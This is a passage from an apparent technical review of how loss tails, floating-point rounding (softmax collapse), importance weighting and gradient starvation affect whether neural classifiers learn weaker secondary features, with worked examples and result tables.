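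Depth also makes the secondary feature's share of the logit depend on where training stops. If all the examples are identical, small-step gradient descent follows the same path through the parameters under every loss, but training stops at different points on it. In a linear model, the secondary feature's share is constant along the path. In the simplest two-layer version, each coefficient is the product of two trained parameters and grows in proportion to its current size. If both coefficients start at 0.01, the secondary feature's share is 3.2% when the margin reaches 1 and 0.7% when it reaches 10. A loss under which training stops at a small margin would therefore leave the secondary feature with a larger share, even though all the examples have the same gradient weight.

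### When rounding makes the gradient exactly zero

In exact arithmetic, the gradient weight of cross-entropy is never zero, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1.

Standard implementations of softmax subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, to avoid overflow. For a confidently correct example, the denominator is then 1 + exp(−m), where m is the margin. Once the margin passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−m) is too small to change the sum. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly 0. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. If software computes the loss in bfloat16, the table's logistic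 weight of 0.000045 at a margin of 10 becomes zero. According to *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), virtually all standard machine-learning libraries have this flaw.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) called this rounding problem Softmax Collapse. Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data. Prieto and colleagues suspected that rounding was the reason grokking often fails to occur without regularisation such as weight decay.

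One of their main tasks was addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained a network with two hidden layers on part of the 12,769 possible pairs, without regularisation, and recorded the fraction of examples whose softmax had collapsed. With 40% of the pairs, the network never did better than chance on the rest. With more training data, it began to generalise but stopped improving when collapse set in. It stopped later when they computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. Since the loss function was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that rounding was responsible.

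They also took a network that was generalising and, from epoch 6,000, multiplied the correct class's logit by zero, which removes its gradient. The network stopped learning. But zeroing the logit also changes the predicted probabilities, and therefore the gradients of the wrong classes, so it only roughly imitates collapse.

Such large margins arise because, on separable data, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted the training data, the updates to its output layer pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. These updates mostly enlarge the logits without changing the predictions. With squared loss, the same scaling would soon push the outputs past their targets.

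Their replacement for softmax, StableMax, uses a slower-growing function than the exponential to turn logits into probabilities:

s(x) = 1 + x for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

StableMax computes each class's probability by dividing its s(x) by the sum of s(x) over all classes. With StableMax, the network generalised on modular arithmetic without regularisation when trained on 40% of the pairs, a setting where it had previously stayed at chance.

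This result alone does not show that rounding was the obstacle, because StableMax also changes the loss tail. For two classes with logits m/2 and −m/2, the gradient weight under StableMax is 1/(a³ + a), where a = 1 + m/2. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.022 at 5 and 0.0045 at 10. The last value is about 100 times the logistic weight at the same margin. StableMax is a power-tailed loss, so a network trained with it gets more gradient from confident examples even in exact arithmetic.

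Barron and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping cross-entropy and correcting only the arithmetic. Their implementation computes the gradient weight as exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)), which equals 1/(1 + exp(m)) but keeps the small number exp(−m) in the numerator, where it isn't lost to rounding. They compared the losses on addition modulo 31, using a small transformer with weight decay and float32 arithmetic. Mean test accuracy was 100.0% with corrected cross-entropy, 94.3% with standard cross-entropy and 97.3% with StableMax, although the last two varied by about 5 points between runs. The final margin was 17.9 with corrected cross-entropy and 3,200 with StableMax.

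The difference was clearer when networks learned sums of squares modulo 97 without weight decay. Test accuracy rose to 61% with both versions of cross-entropy. When the margins reached the rounding threshold, accuracy fell to 23% with the standard version but rose to 85% with the corrected one. Both versions had the same exponential tail, so the tail alone did not prevent further learning. Adam probably helped by enlarging the tiny gradients. With plain gradient descent, Prieto and colleagues found a second rounding problem, in which many updates were too small to change the weights, and they could not produce grokking without a learning-rate schedule.

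Prieto and colleagues also tried to stop the logits from growing without changing the loss. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no long delay after fitting the training data. This suggests that growing logits can slow learning even before rounding stops it.

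StableMax did less well outside arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues report these accuracies, with top-5 accuracy for the text collection WikiText-103, where a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the network's five best guesses:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
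| ⊥Grad with softmax | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

Two reasoning models, HRM and TRM, use StableMax anyway for stability, according to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026). The paper also tests variants that follow the exponential more closely, in the hope of recovering softmax's accuracy.

Later work suggests that collapse doesn't always end learning. Rounding sets the gradient on the correct logit to zero but leaves the gradients on the wrong logits, so they no longer sum to zero. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, show that this imbalance makes the weights drift until some examples fall back below the threshold. Their gradients then return suddenly, and Adam, which has adapted to tiny gradients, takes a very large step. The loss spikes, and in modular division each spike came with a jump in test accuracy. Computing only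 the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports a case where collapse seems to have sped up generalisation. With the weight norm held unusually high, a float32 run with a 31% collapse rate generalised after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit run had not generalised after 60,000.

Rounding probably explains little of the feature neglect in ordinary image classifiers. None of these experiments compared a strong feature with a secondary one. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, though some examples do reach them. When Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-style language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in highly predictable phrases such as "example.org". In an image network trained for a million steps, about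 half the examples had a loss of exactly zero.

Logging the number of examples with a loss of exactly zero makes rounding easy to check for. The logged gradient weights should be calculated from the margin, because subtracting the predicted probability from 1 repeats the rounding error and can give a weight of zero when the true weight is small but nonzero.

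## Where training ends up under each loss

Many classifiers can fit the same training data. Over a long training run, the examples' cumulative effect on the coefficients determines which of these classifiers the model approaches. For linear models, theorists can describe that classifier exactly under several kinds of loss.

On separable data the coefficients may grow without bound, so most of the theorems describe only their direction, which is the coefficient vector divided by its length. The direction alone determines every predicted class.

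### Exponential tails

Soudry and colleagues prove that, under a loss with an exponential tail, the coefficient vector after t steps of gradient descent is

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest coefficient vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. The starting point and learning rate affect only the remainder, provided the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable.

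Training approaches the max-margin solution because only the examples tied for the smallest margin, called support vectors, affect its direction in the long run. The coefficient vector therefore becomes a sum of support vectors with nonnegative weights, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution. So a secondary feature absent from all the support vectors has a coefficient of zero in ŵ, however well it predicts the labels of the other examples.

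Convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A run that has taken 1,000 steps must reach a million to halve the distance and a trillion to halve it again. The training loss falls much faster, so it can be tiny long before the direction has settled. Although training is heading toward the max-margin solution, a classifier trained for an ordinary length of time may still be far from it.

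The theorem treats an intercept as the coefficient of a constant feature, so the intercept counts towards the length being minimised. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the result to an intercept with its own learning rate, which changes how heavily the intercept counts.

### Power tails

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) covers a much wider class of losses. The regularisation path is the path traced by the classifier with the lowest training loss as B, the maximum allowed length of its coefficient vector, increases. Ji and colleagues prove that if either this path or gradient descent settles on a direction, both settle on the same one. The theorem requires small steps and a convex loss that decreases strictly to zero. Under these conditions, the direction that training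 settles on can be found by working out which direction has the lowest loss when B is very large, which is simpler than analysing training itself.

Scaling a unit coefficient vector to length B multiplies every margin by B. With the loss exp(−m), the total is Σ exp(−B·mᵢ). As B grows, the term with the smallest margin dominates this sum, so the best direction approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin. With the loss 1/m, the total is Σ 1/(B·mᵢ), which equals Σ 1/mᵢ divided by B. The best direction therefore doesn't depend on B, and every example continues to influence it.

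Under a loss of 1/m, an example with a margin of 5 has four times the gradient weight of one with a margin of 10. The ratio stays at four if both margins double, whereas under cross-entropy it grows.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with one cloud of negative points and two clouds of positive points. The exponential loss leads to the max-margin direction, which the upper positive cloud does not affect. Under the losses 1/(1 + m) and 1/(1 + m)², the same cloud pulls the classifier away from that direction.

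A loss that falls as m⁻ᵇ can leave a much smaller margin on the hardest examples. For this loss, Ji and colleagues construct datasets of n examples on which the best possible margin stays constant while the margin that training reaches shrinks as n^(−1/(b+1)). With b = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is of the order of one hundredth. They present this as a justification for exponential tails, but its strength depends on how much large margins help on new data. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) found that the classic error bounds based on training margins gave no meaningful results in the heavily overparameterised models it studied.

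Under some losses, training never settles on a direction. Ji and colleagues construct a loss that switches between exp(−m) and 1/m infinitely often, at points chosen so that the best direction keeps oscillating.

### Squared loss

Squared loss has a finite target, so the coefficients themselves converge. If the model has more coefficients than examples, many settings usually fit every target exactly. Gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, because each update is a weighted sum of the training examples and only one exact fit can be written as such a sum. Starting elsewhere can lead to a different exact fit. With an exponentially tailed loss, the starting point doesn't matter in the long run.

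An exact fit to targets of +1 and −1 gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so it is a uniform-margin solution. The max-margin solution only has to give every example a margin of at least 1, so its weight vector can have a smaller norm, and some examples can have much larger margins than others.

### A rare feature that accompanies a strong one

A worked example shows what these limits mean for a secondary feature. Suppose every training example has a signed strong feature of 1, and one example in ten also has a signed secondary feature of 1. The common examples have a margin of w₁ and the rare ones a margin of w₁ + w₂. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps on the average loss, the coefficients follow

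dw₁/dt = 0.9·g(w₁) + 0.1·g(w₁ + w₂)

dw₂/dt = 0.1·g(w₁ + w₂)

Under the exponential loss, dividing the first equation by the second gives dw₁/dw₂ = 1 + 9·exp(w₂), and therefore

w₁ = w₂ + 9·(exp(w₂) − 1)

If a fraction q of the examples are rare, (1 − q)/q replaces the 9. The secondary coefficient always keeps growing, but it reaches 1 only when w₁ is about 16.5, which takes roughly 15 million units of time. The table gives w₂ as a percentage of w₁, using 1/(1 + m) as the power-tailed loss.

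| Time t | Exponential | Power tail | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 9.1% |

All four losses start near 10%, because at first every example has the same gradient weight and one in ten contains the secondary feature.

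The limit for the power tail follows from the requirement that the direction stop changing. Each step must then point along the coefficient vector itself, so the ratio r = w₂/w₁ has to equal the ratio of the two gradients:

r = 0.1 / (0.9·(1 + r)² + 0.1)

The solution is r ≈ 0.086. A steeper power lowers it, to about 0.081 for a loss of 1/m² and 0.057 for 1/m¹⁰.

Under squared loss, the network first learns the secondary feature and then unlearns it. By t = 2.6, w₂ has risen to 0.078 and w₁ to 0.922, so the rare examples have just reached their target margin of 1. The common examples are still short of theirs and keep pushing w₁ up. This carries the rare examples past their target, where their gradient weight is negative, and they push w₂ back to zero. Training ends the same way under any other loss with a single finite target, because every example can have the target margin only if w₂ =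 0. Hinge loss also stops at a finite margin but has no negative gradient weights, so w₂ stays at 0.09, its value when the rare examples passed a margin of 1.

In this example, then, a heavier tail preserves a rare secondary feature and a finite target removes it. The exponential loss has the same limiting direction as squared loss but approaches it so slowly that the feature keeps most of its initial share. (Both kinds of example are support vectors here, but the rare ones have zero weight in the max-margin solution. In such degenerate cases, Soudry and colleagues' remainder can grow as log log t, as w₂ does here.)

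The tail makes less practical difference than the limits suggest. After a million units of time, the secondary coefficient is 6.5% of the strong one under the exponential loss and 8.6% under the power tail. If the two features pointed to different classes, the strong feature would determine the prediction under every loss in the table. The choice of loss would matter on an example that has only the secondary feature. Models trained with the exponential, power-tailed and hinge losses would classify it correctly, while a model fully trained with squared loss would give it a logit of zero.

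### A rare feature that replaces a strong one

The conclusion reverses when the rare examples can be classified only by the secondary feature. Suppose 90% of examples have only the strong feature and the other 10% have only the secondary one. The max-margin solution then gives both features the same coefficient, since each has to produce a margin of 1 by itself. Squared loss and hinge loss also give equal coefficients. Under a loss of 1/m, w₂/w₁ ends at (0.1/0.9)^(1/3), or about 0.48.

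| Final value of w₂/w₁ | Secondary feature accompanies the strong one | Secondary feature replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 1 |
| Power tail (1/m) | 0.086 | 0.48 |
| Squared | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | 0.091 | 1 |

Under a power tail, the easy majority of examples keeps its influence on training, which helps the secondary feature in the first case and hinders it in the second. Whether changing the tail will help therefore depends on which examples contain the neglected feature, and a diagnosis has to establish this first. In the brightness experiment, every picture had the strong feature, as in the first case. Training sets such as Waterbirds mix the two cases, because the core feature appears both in the many examples where the background agrees with it and in the few where the background conflicts.

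The slow convergence also matters here because, under the exponential loss, w₂/w₁ rises only from 0.53 at t = 100 to 0.84 at t = 1,000,000.

### Importance weights

Importance weighting multiplies a rare group's loss by a larger number to offset its rarity. Under cross-entropy, this does not change the final direction when the data are separable. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not change the max-margin solution. Weights also have no effect on an exact fit under squared loss, since a fit with zero error has zero error under any weighting.

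Wang and colleagues show that a power tail lets the weights keep their effect. If the loss falls as 1/mᵅ and example i has weight aᵢ, gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises

Σᵢ aᵢ / mᵢᵅ

among coefficient vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. A larger aᵢ makes a small margin on that example more expensive.

In the first worked example, giving the rare examples a weight of 9 makes their total weight equal to that of the common ones. This raises the limit of w₂/w₁ under the 1/m loss from 0.086 to 0.35. The limit stays at zero under squared loss and exponential loss, but under exponential loss the weighting has a large effect during training. When w₁ reaches 10, w₂ is 22% of w₁, compared with 7% without weighting. This helps explain why weighting can work with cross-entropy if training stops early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026)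 studies the training dynamics of this effect.

The weights may have to be much larger than usual. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes in a very high-dimensional space, where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but the test set is balanced. Their guarantee for the 1/m loss requires a weight of about τ³ on the smaller class, instead of the usual τ. If the larger class has ten times as many examples, the weight is about 1,000.

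The cube comes from the loss's tail, where an example with weight a and margin m has a weighted gradient of a/m². In so many dimensions the examples barely overlap, so an example's margin is roughly proportional to its own contribution to the coefficient vector. That contribution grows in proportion to the weighted gradient, so m is proportional to a/m², and therefore to the cube root of a. An eightfold weight, for example, only doubles an example's contribution. To balance the totals, each example in the smaller class must contribute τ times as much as one in the larger class, which takes a weight of τ³. With these weights, the test error tends to zero as the data grow, provided the class centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

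The network experiments are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues trained unregularised networks until they fitted every training example, then measured accuracy on balanced test sets. One task was classifying hair colour in a 2% sample of CelebA, in which the smallest group had 33 pictures. The other was telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs. Standard weights are the inverse of the group's size. The enlarged weights are the standard ones squared for CelebA and raised to the power 3/2 for CIFAR-10.

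| Importance weights | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, power tail | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, power tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Standard | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Enlarged | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

As the theory predicts, the weights raised accuracy under the power tail but did not help under cross-entropy. Without weights, the power tail did worse than cross-entropy on both tasks, as one would expect if the minority examples were the hard ones. This result is a good reason not to rely on a heavy tail alone to correct neglect.

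Stopping early was at least as effective on CelebA. When Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy, cross-entropy with standard weights reached 84.9%, higher than any fully trained network in the table. The power tail reached 84.0% with the same weights and 85.9% with squared weights, so early stopping removed most of its advantage. On the cats and dogs, it kept a small lead, with 63.4% against 62.5% for cross-entropy with standard weights.

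Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 43.1% for networks fully trained with cross-entropy and 53.3% for the power tail after tuning the power and the weights. Discarding pictures until all four groups were the same size gave 72.1% with cross-entropy, but this left only 132 pictures and the result varied widely between runs (standard error 8.6 points). Group DRO gave 60.4% with cross-entropy and 66.5% with the power tail. All these accuracies are for complete networks, so they can't show whether the weights changed the hidden features or only the last layer.

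### When the loss stops mattering

With enough features, the max-margin solution and the smallest-norm exact fit become identical. Muthukumar and colleagues prove this for random data with Gaussian features. With that many features, every training example becomes a support vector with a margin of exactly 1, so the max-margin solution, which is the smallest-norm weight vector with margins of at least 1, also fits every target exactly. Logistic, hinge and squared loss then lead to the same classifier, given a suitable optimiser for each.

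If all d features have equal variance, it is enough that

d > 10·n·ln n + n − 1

where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, this means about 70,000 features, and the losses then agree with a probability of at least 99.8%. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that for independent features the dimension must grow faster than the number of examples, and they find a sharp transition between disagreement and agreement when the features are Gaussian. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) extends the result in approximate form to a wider range of losses.

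A strong feature makes agreement harder to guarantee. When features have different variances, Muthukumar and colleagues' condition requires the sum of the variances to be more than about 16 million times the largest one for 1,000 examples. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In one of their simulations, with 529 examples and 12,167 features of two different variances, every example became a support vector at settings that the theorem does not cover.

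The first worked example shows how extra dimensions affect a rare feature. The dataset has 90 common and 10 rare examples, each with a private feature that no other example has, like the random detail that lets a network memorise a picture. If the private features have size 10, the smallest-norm exact fit has w₁ = 0.498 and w₂ = 0.046. The secondary coefficient is then 9.2% of the strong one, compared with zero without the private features. Every example is a support vector, so cross-entropy approaches the same direction. If the private features have size 1, the losses still agree, but the ratio falls to 1.0%.

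The private features make up the difference between the common and rare examples, so a finite target no longer forces the secondary coefficient to zero. A finite target therefore removes a redundant feature when the model cannot easily memorise individual examples. Similarly, Puli and colleagues' proof that a uniform-margin classifier ignores the shortcut assumes fewer features than training examples.

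The secondary feature remains weak under every loss in these calculations. As the private features grow, its coefficient approaches 10% of the strong feature's, the same ratio as after the first training step. The losses can agree on a solution whether or not it is accurate. In Muthukumar and colleagues' model, the test error of the common solution can tend to zero or to 50%, depending on how much of the variance lies in the useful features.

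### Deep networks and other optimisers

Part of the theory for exponential tails also applies to deep networks. The earliest extensions covered homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li observed in 2020 that the normalised margin (the smallest margin, corrected for parameter size) kept growing during training on MNIST and CIFAR, as their theorem predicted.

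*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers networks with residual connections and a broader range of activation functions. Under the exponential loss, the normalised margin increases almost steadily and the parameters converge to a direction that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of a margin-maximisation problem. The theorem assumes that the network is nearly homogeneous and the data are already well separated. Its conclusion is weaker than in the linear case, where these conditions identify the unique max-margin solution. A deep network's problem isn't convex, so a solution that satisfies them need not have the largest margin available. The conditions also don't determine which features the network will use to obtain its margins.

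The optimiser changes which margin training maximises. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to Adam and Muon. It also reviews earlier work showing that, in linear models, Adam favours the classifier whose largest coefficient is smallest, rather than the one with the shortest coefficient vector. In the first worked example, when w₁ is 1, all values of w₂ from 0 to 1 satisfy that criterion equally well, so it no longer pushes the secondary feature's share towards zero.

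Under the exponential loss, an idealised Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, and so moves every coefficient by the same amount, would keep w₁ and w₂ equal throughout training. In this example, changing the optimiser raises the secondary coefficient from less than 10% of the strong one to 100%, a far larger effect than any change to the loss's tail. The same rule would also amplify rare features that predict the labels only by chance. Real Adam is less predictable because its bias towards large margins depends on the learning-rate schedule, according to *Watch Your Step* (2026).

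## The gradient starvation argument and what it assumes

Two theorems support the claim that a strong feature starves a weaker one of gradient. The 2018 theorem describes how a small network learns a common feature and a rare one during training. The 2021 theorem instead describes the solution a very wide network ends up with and how it would change if one feature were stronger.

### A common feature and a rare one

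Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy. Every example in one class contains a common feature, and a fraction q also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class. They also assume that inputs from opposite classes never have a positive inner product and that each hidden unit initially responds to only one class. Each class then trains its own hidden units, so analyzing one unit is enough.

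Let a and b be the unit's weights on the common and rare features, and let v be the weight that connects the unit to the logit. An example with only the common feature has a margin of va, and an example with both features has a margin of v(a + b). If training takes very small steps, the weights grow as

da/dt = (1 − q)·v·g(va) + q·v·g(v(a + b))

db/dt = q·v·g(v(a + b))

where g is the gradient weight of cross-entropy. With v fixed at 1, these are the equations of the earlier linear example in which a rare feature accompanies a strong one.

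Examples with both features have the larger margin and therefore the smaller gradient weight. Putting this smaller weight in place of g(va) in the first equation gives

da/dt ≥ (1/q)·db/dt

If a is at least b/q at the start, it therefore remains so throughout training. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least p. The least confident examples have only the common feature, so va equals log(p/(1 − p)) at that moment. An example with only the rare feature would have a logit of vb, which is at most q times as large. The network's confidence in that example is therefore at most

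σ(q·log(p/(1 − p)))

When the rare feature occurs in 10% of the class and the common feature gives 99.99% confidence, the common feature's logit is 9.21. The rare feature's logit is then at most 0.92, which corresponds to 72% confidence. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give these upper bounds:

| Share of the class with the rare feature | Common feature gives 99% | Common feature gives 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
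| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

The gradient starvation argument includes the claim that the network cannot classify an example with only the rare feature. This is too strong, because any confidence above 50% gives the correct label. But almost any well-learned feature that pointed to the other class would outweigh a logit of 0.92.

The starting condition also favours the common feature, whose weight must start at least ten times as large as the rare feature's when q is 0.1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a version that drops the condition and adds a term for the initial weights. If both weights start at 0.1, and a and v are equal when training stops, the bound rises from 72% to about 77%.

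### How much of the bound comes from saturation

The 72% figure does not depend on saturation. If every example kept the same gradient weight throughout training, a would grow exactly 1/q times as fast as b, and the rare feature would still end at 72%. The inequality shows only that saturation widens the gap between the two features. To calculate by how much, we can fix v at 1, start both weights at zero and solve the two equations numerically. When the common feature gives 99.99% confidence, the rare one gives 66% instead of 72%, so most of the gap at that point comes from how often each feature occurs.

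Saturation matters much more when we compare training with and without the common feature, the test proposed in the first section. In the same model, the common feature takes about 10,500 units of time to reach 99.99% confidence. In that time, the rare feature would reach a logit of 6.95, or 99.9% confidence, without the common feature, but it reaches only 0.67 with it. The rare feature occurs in the same 10% of examples in both cases, but when the common feature is present, it has already made the model confident and correct on those examples.

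### Features as directions in a very wide network

*Gradient Starvation* analyzes networks in the kernel regime, where the logits are a linear function of the parameters. Let θ be the change in the parameters since the start of training. The logits, measured relative to their starting values, are then Φθ, where each row of the matrix Φ contains the derivatives of one example's logit with respect to all the parameters. Multiplying each row by its example's label gives the matrix YΦ, and the vector of margins is m = YΦθ.

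Pezeshki and colleagues define features through the singular value decomposition of this label-signed matrix:

YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in parameter space, and they call these directions features. The diagonal matrix S contains a strength sⱼ for each feature. The entry uᵢⱼ of U is the amount of feature j in example i, with a positive sign if the feature points to the right class. The network's response to the features is

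z = Uᵀm = S Vᵀθ

The margin of example i is the sum of uᵢⱼzⱼ over all features j. A large response zⱼ therefore raises the margin of every example in which feature j points toward the correct label.

The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, (μ/2)‖θ‖², where μ sets the strength of the decay. Without weight decay, the response would not converge to a final value on separable data.

### One gradient weight for each example

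The next step replaces the parameters with one variable per example. For any number α between 0 and 1,

log(1 + exp(−m)) ≥ H(α) − αm

where H(α) = −α·log α − (1 − α)·log(1 − α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The right-hand side is a straight line in m that touches the loss curve at one point. The two sides are equal when α = 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is the example's gradient weight.

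Minimising the loss over the parameters is therefore equivalent to solving the dual problem, a maximisation over the gradient weights. At the optimum, the parameters are the sum of the rows of YΦ, with row i weighted by αᵢ/μ.

Gradient ascent on the dual problem changes the vector of gradient weights as

dα/dt = η·[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/μ)·U S² Uᵀ α]

where the logarithm applies to each example separately. When α stops changing, the second term equals the vector of margins, and the final response is

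z = (1/μ)·S² Uᵀ α

The matrix U S² Uᵀ links the examples. Its entry for examples i and k is positive if a training step that raises the margin of one also raises the margin of the other. The examples are not linked if all the features are equally strong, or if each feature occurs in only one example. In every other case, raising one example's margin changes the gradient weights of other examples, which in turn changes the responses to other features.

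Pezeshki and colleagues point out that α in these equations need not follow the path of actual training. Only the endpoints are guaranteed to agree. Their theorem is therefore about where training ends, although gradient starvation is usually described as something that happens during training.

### The definition and the theorem

Feature i starves feature j if strengthening feature i lowers the final response to feature j:

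dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0

The printed definition in *Gradient Starvation* has the wrong index, so it gives the derivative of zᵢ, the response to the stronger feature itself. The theorem makes the intended meaning clear, as does the paper's web summary, which gives the condition as dz₂/ds₁ < 0.

The theorem covers two features and two examples with

U = [ √(1 − δ²)  −δ ; δ  √(1 − δ²) ]

where the semicolon separates the rows and δ is a small positive number. The first example consists almost entirely of feature 1, and the second almost entirely of feature 2. The second example also contains a little of feature 1, which points to the right class. The first contains a little of feature 2, which points to the wrong class. If feature 1 is the stronger of the two, the theorem states that dz₂/d(s₁²) is negative, so feature 1 starves feature 2.

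The published proof uses several approximations and long formulas, but a short calculation gives the same sign. To first order in δ,

dz₂/d(s₁²) = −δ·C·[α₂(1 − α₂) − α₁(1 − α₁)]

where C is positive and α(1 − α) is the rate at which an example's gradient weight falls as its margin grows. The two terms in the brackets are two opposing effects. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margin of the second example, which then pushes less for feature 2. It also raises the margin of the first example, which then pushes less against feature 2. The first effect is larger because the second example is less saturated, so its gradient weight still has further to fall.

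The formula also implies that starvation should not occur when δ is negative, meaning that the strong feature points to the wrong class in the second example. Strengthening that feature then lowers the example's margin and raises the response to feature 2. This is the kernel version of a conflicting example, such as a waterbird on land, which keeps a large gradient weight as long as the background misleads the network.

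Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate starvation with a larger overlap, using 0.8 on the diagonal of U and ±0.6 off it. When they raised s₁ from 2 to 6 and kept s₂ at 2, the final response to feature 1 rose and the response to feature 2 fell. With μ = 0.1, solving the equations gives z₂ = 0.53 at s₁ = 2 and 0.36 at s₁ = 6. The web summary goes up to s₁ = 8, where z₂ is 0.28. As s₁ rises from 2 to 8, the gradient weight of the second example falls from 0.066 to 0.012.

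### Squared loss in the same setting

Under squared loss with a target margin of 1, the gradient weight of example i is 1 − mᵢ. Leaving out weight decay for the moment, gradient descent changes the parameters as

dθ/dt = V S Uᵀ(1 − m)

where the 1 stands for a vector of ones. Multiplying both sides by S Vᵀ turns this into an equation for the responses. Since Uᵀm = z, the result is

dz/dt = S²(Uᵀ1 − z)

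Each response has its own equation. If tⱼ is the sum of feature j's entries in U, then training from zero gives

zⱼ = tⱼ·(1 − exp(−sⱼ²t))

The strength of feature 1 does not appear in the equation for feature 2, either during training or at the end. Adding weight decay shrinks the final response to tⱼ·sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + μ), which still does not depend on any other feature's strength. By the definition above, squared loss delays weak features without starving them, though the delay can look like starvation if training stops early.

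The table compares the final responses under the two losses for Pezeshki and colleagues' two examples, with μ at 0.1.

| s₁ | z₁, cross-entropy | z₂, cross-entropy | z₁, squared | z₂, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6.96 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

The response to feature 2 is larger under cross-entropy in every row, because cross-entropy pushes all the margins higher. But relative to the response to feature 1, it falls from 14% to 4% under cross-entropy and stays at about 14% under squared loss. The relative size matters more for predictions on examples where the features disagree.

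The difference comes from the bracket in the formula for dz₂/d(s₁²). For a general smooth loss, the bracket contains the difference between the loss's curvature at the second example's margin and its curvature at the first's. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the two effects cancel. The curvature of cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, and so does that of a power-tailed loss such as 1/(1 + m), so a heavier tail does not eliminate starvation in this sense.

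In an appendix, Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared loss are reported to be more robust because they avoid gradient starvation. They think the main obstacle to using squared loss for classification is choosing the targets, since some cats look more cat-like than others and there is no obvious reason to give them all the same score.

### Why colour and shape are not singular directions

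The result for squared loss depends on what counts as a feature. In the theorem, features are singular directions computed from the whole training set, and these rarely coincide with the features people worry about, such as colour and shape.

Two named features that both predict every label cannot both be features in the theorem's sense, which are singular directions. The columns of U are orthogonal, so the products of any two columns' matching entries add up to zero. Two columns with only positive entries would have a positive sum, so at most one singular direction can point to the right class in every example. The digit and the vehicle therefore cannot both be the theorem's features in the joined images, where either half predicts every label. The earlier control calculation, where every example had a strong feature of 3 and a secondary feature of 1, has only one singular direction, which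 contains both features in a ratio of 3:1.

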